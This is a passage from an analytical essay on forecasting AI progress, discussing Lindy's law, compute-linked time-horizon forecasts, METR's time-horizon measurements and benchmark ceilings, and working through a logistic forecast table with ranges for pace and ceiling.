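Astral Codex Ten accepts that all exponential growth ends but objects to assuming that it is ending now. For years, UN forecasters expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. Forecasters also repeatedly predicted that growth in new solar power would flatten, and it did not. These examples show that knowing a limit exists is not enough to predict when growth will slow. They don't show how often such forecasts fail, because they were chosen for having failed.

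The essay favors forecasts that model the cause of the growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, links the time horizon to OpenAI's spending on compute, using the company's projections to 2030. Accounting for the expected slowdown in compute growth delays its forecast of when models will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. This forecast can also be wrong, but readers can check its reason for a slowdown against actual spending.

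For someone with no model of the cause, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the version used in the essay, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of

x/(T + x)

of ending within the next x years. Counting seven years of rapid AI progress, since 2019, the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

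The answer depends on when the trend is taken to have begun. If it began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was about a year and a half old in early 2026, and the same formula gives a 57% chance that it will end within two years. The rule also makes no sense for a single benchmark close to its ceiling, because a score that has risen from 10% to 90% in two years cannot keep rising at that pace for another two.

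Extending the exponential has also failed. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that forecasts made in January 2026 looked much too conservative a month later. However, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with a revised set of tasks as with the original.

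The time horizon also has a practical limit. METR says that its tasks are becoming too easy for the best models, which makes the results more sensitive to how they are analysed. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Although the time horizon has no maximum, measuring it still requires hard enough tasks. Without them, an apparent bend in the curve may again come from the test rather than from the models.

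### A forecast with a range

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by starting from the middle of the curve, taking the ceiling from an audit and keeping the horizon short. A range can express the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the best score on a test has risen from 35% to 50% in six months, over several releases, and an audit puts the ceiling between 85% and 95%. The table gives the logistic forecast if capability grows at the same pace, half that pace or twice that pace. Each range spans the forecasts for the two ceilings.

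| Time ahead | Half the pace | Same pace | Twice the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 57% | 63–65% | 73–76% |
| 1 year | 63–65% | 73–76% | 82–89% |
| 2 years | 73–76% | 82–89% | 85–95% |

Over six months, the assumed ceiling changes the forecast by at most 3 points, while the assumed pace changes it by nearly 20. The pace could realistically double, since the ECI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024. Over two years, the ceiling matters as much as the pace if progress is fast, because the score will be close to its limit by then.

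The table leaves out errors in the two starting scores. On a 200-question test, the gain of 15 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower. Retesting the models several times would reduce part of this error, and results from other benchmarks would help distinguish a real change of pace from a lucky release.

Forecasters also need to specify the version of the test, the tools and the number of attempts. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% can be compared with a later record because they gave a date and said it was for the best public systems. Testing their forecast of 54% requires running newer models with the same simple tools.
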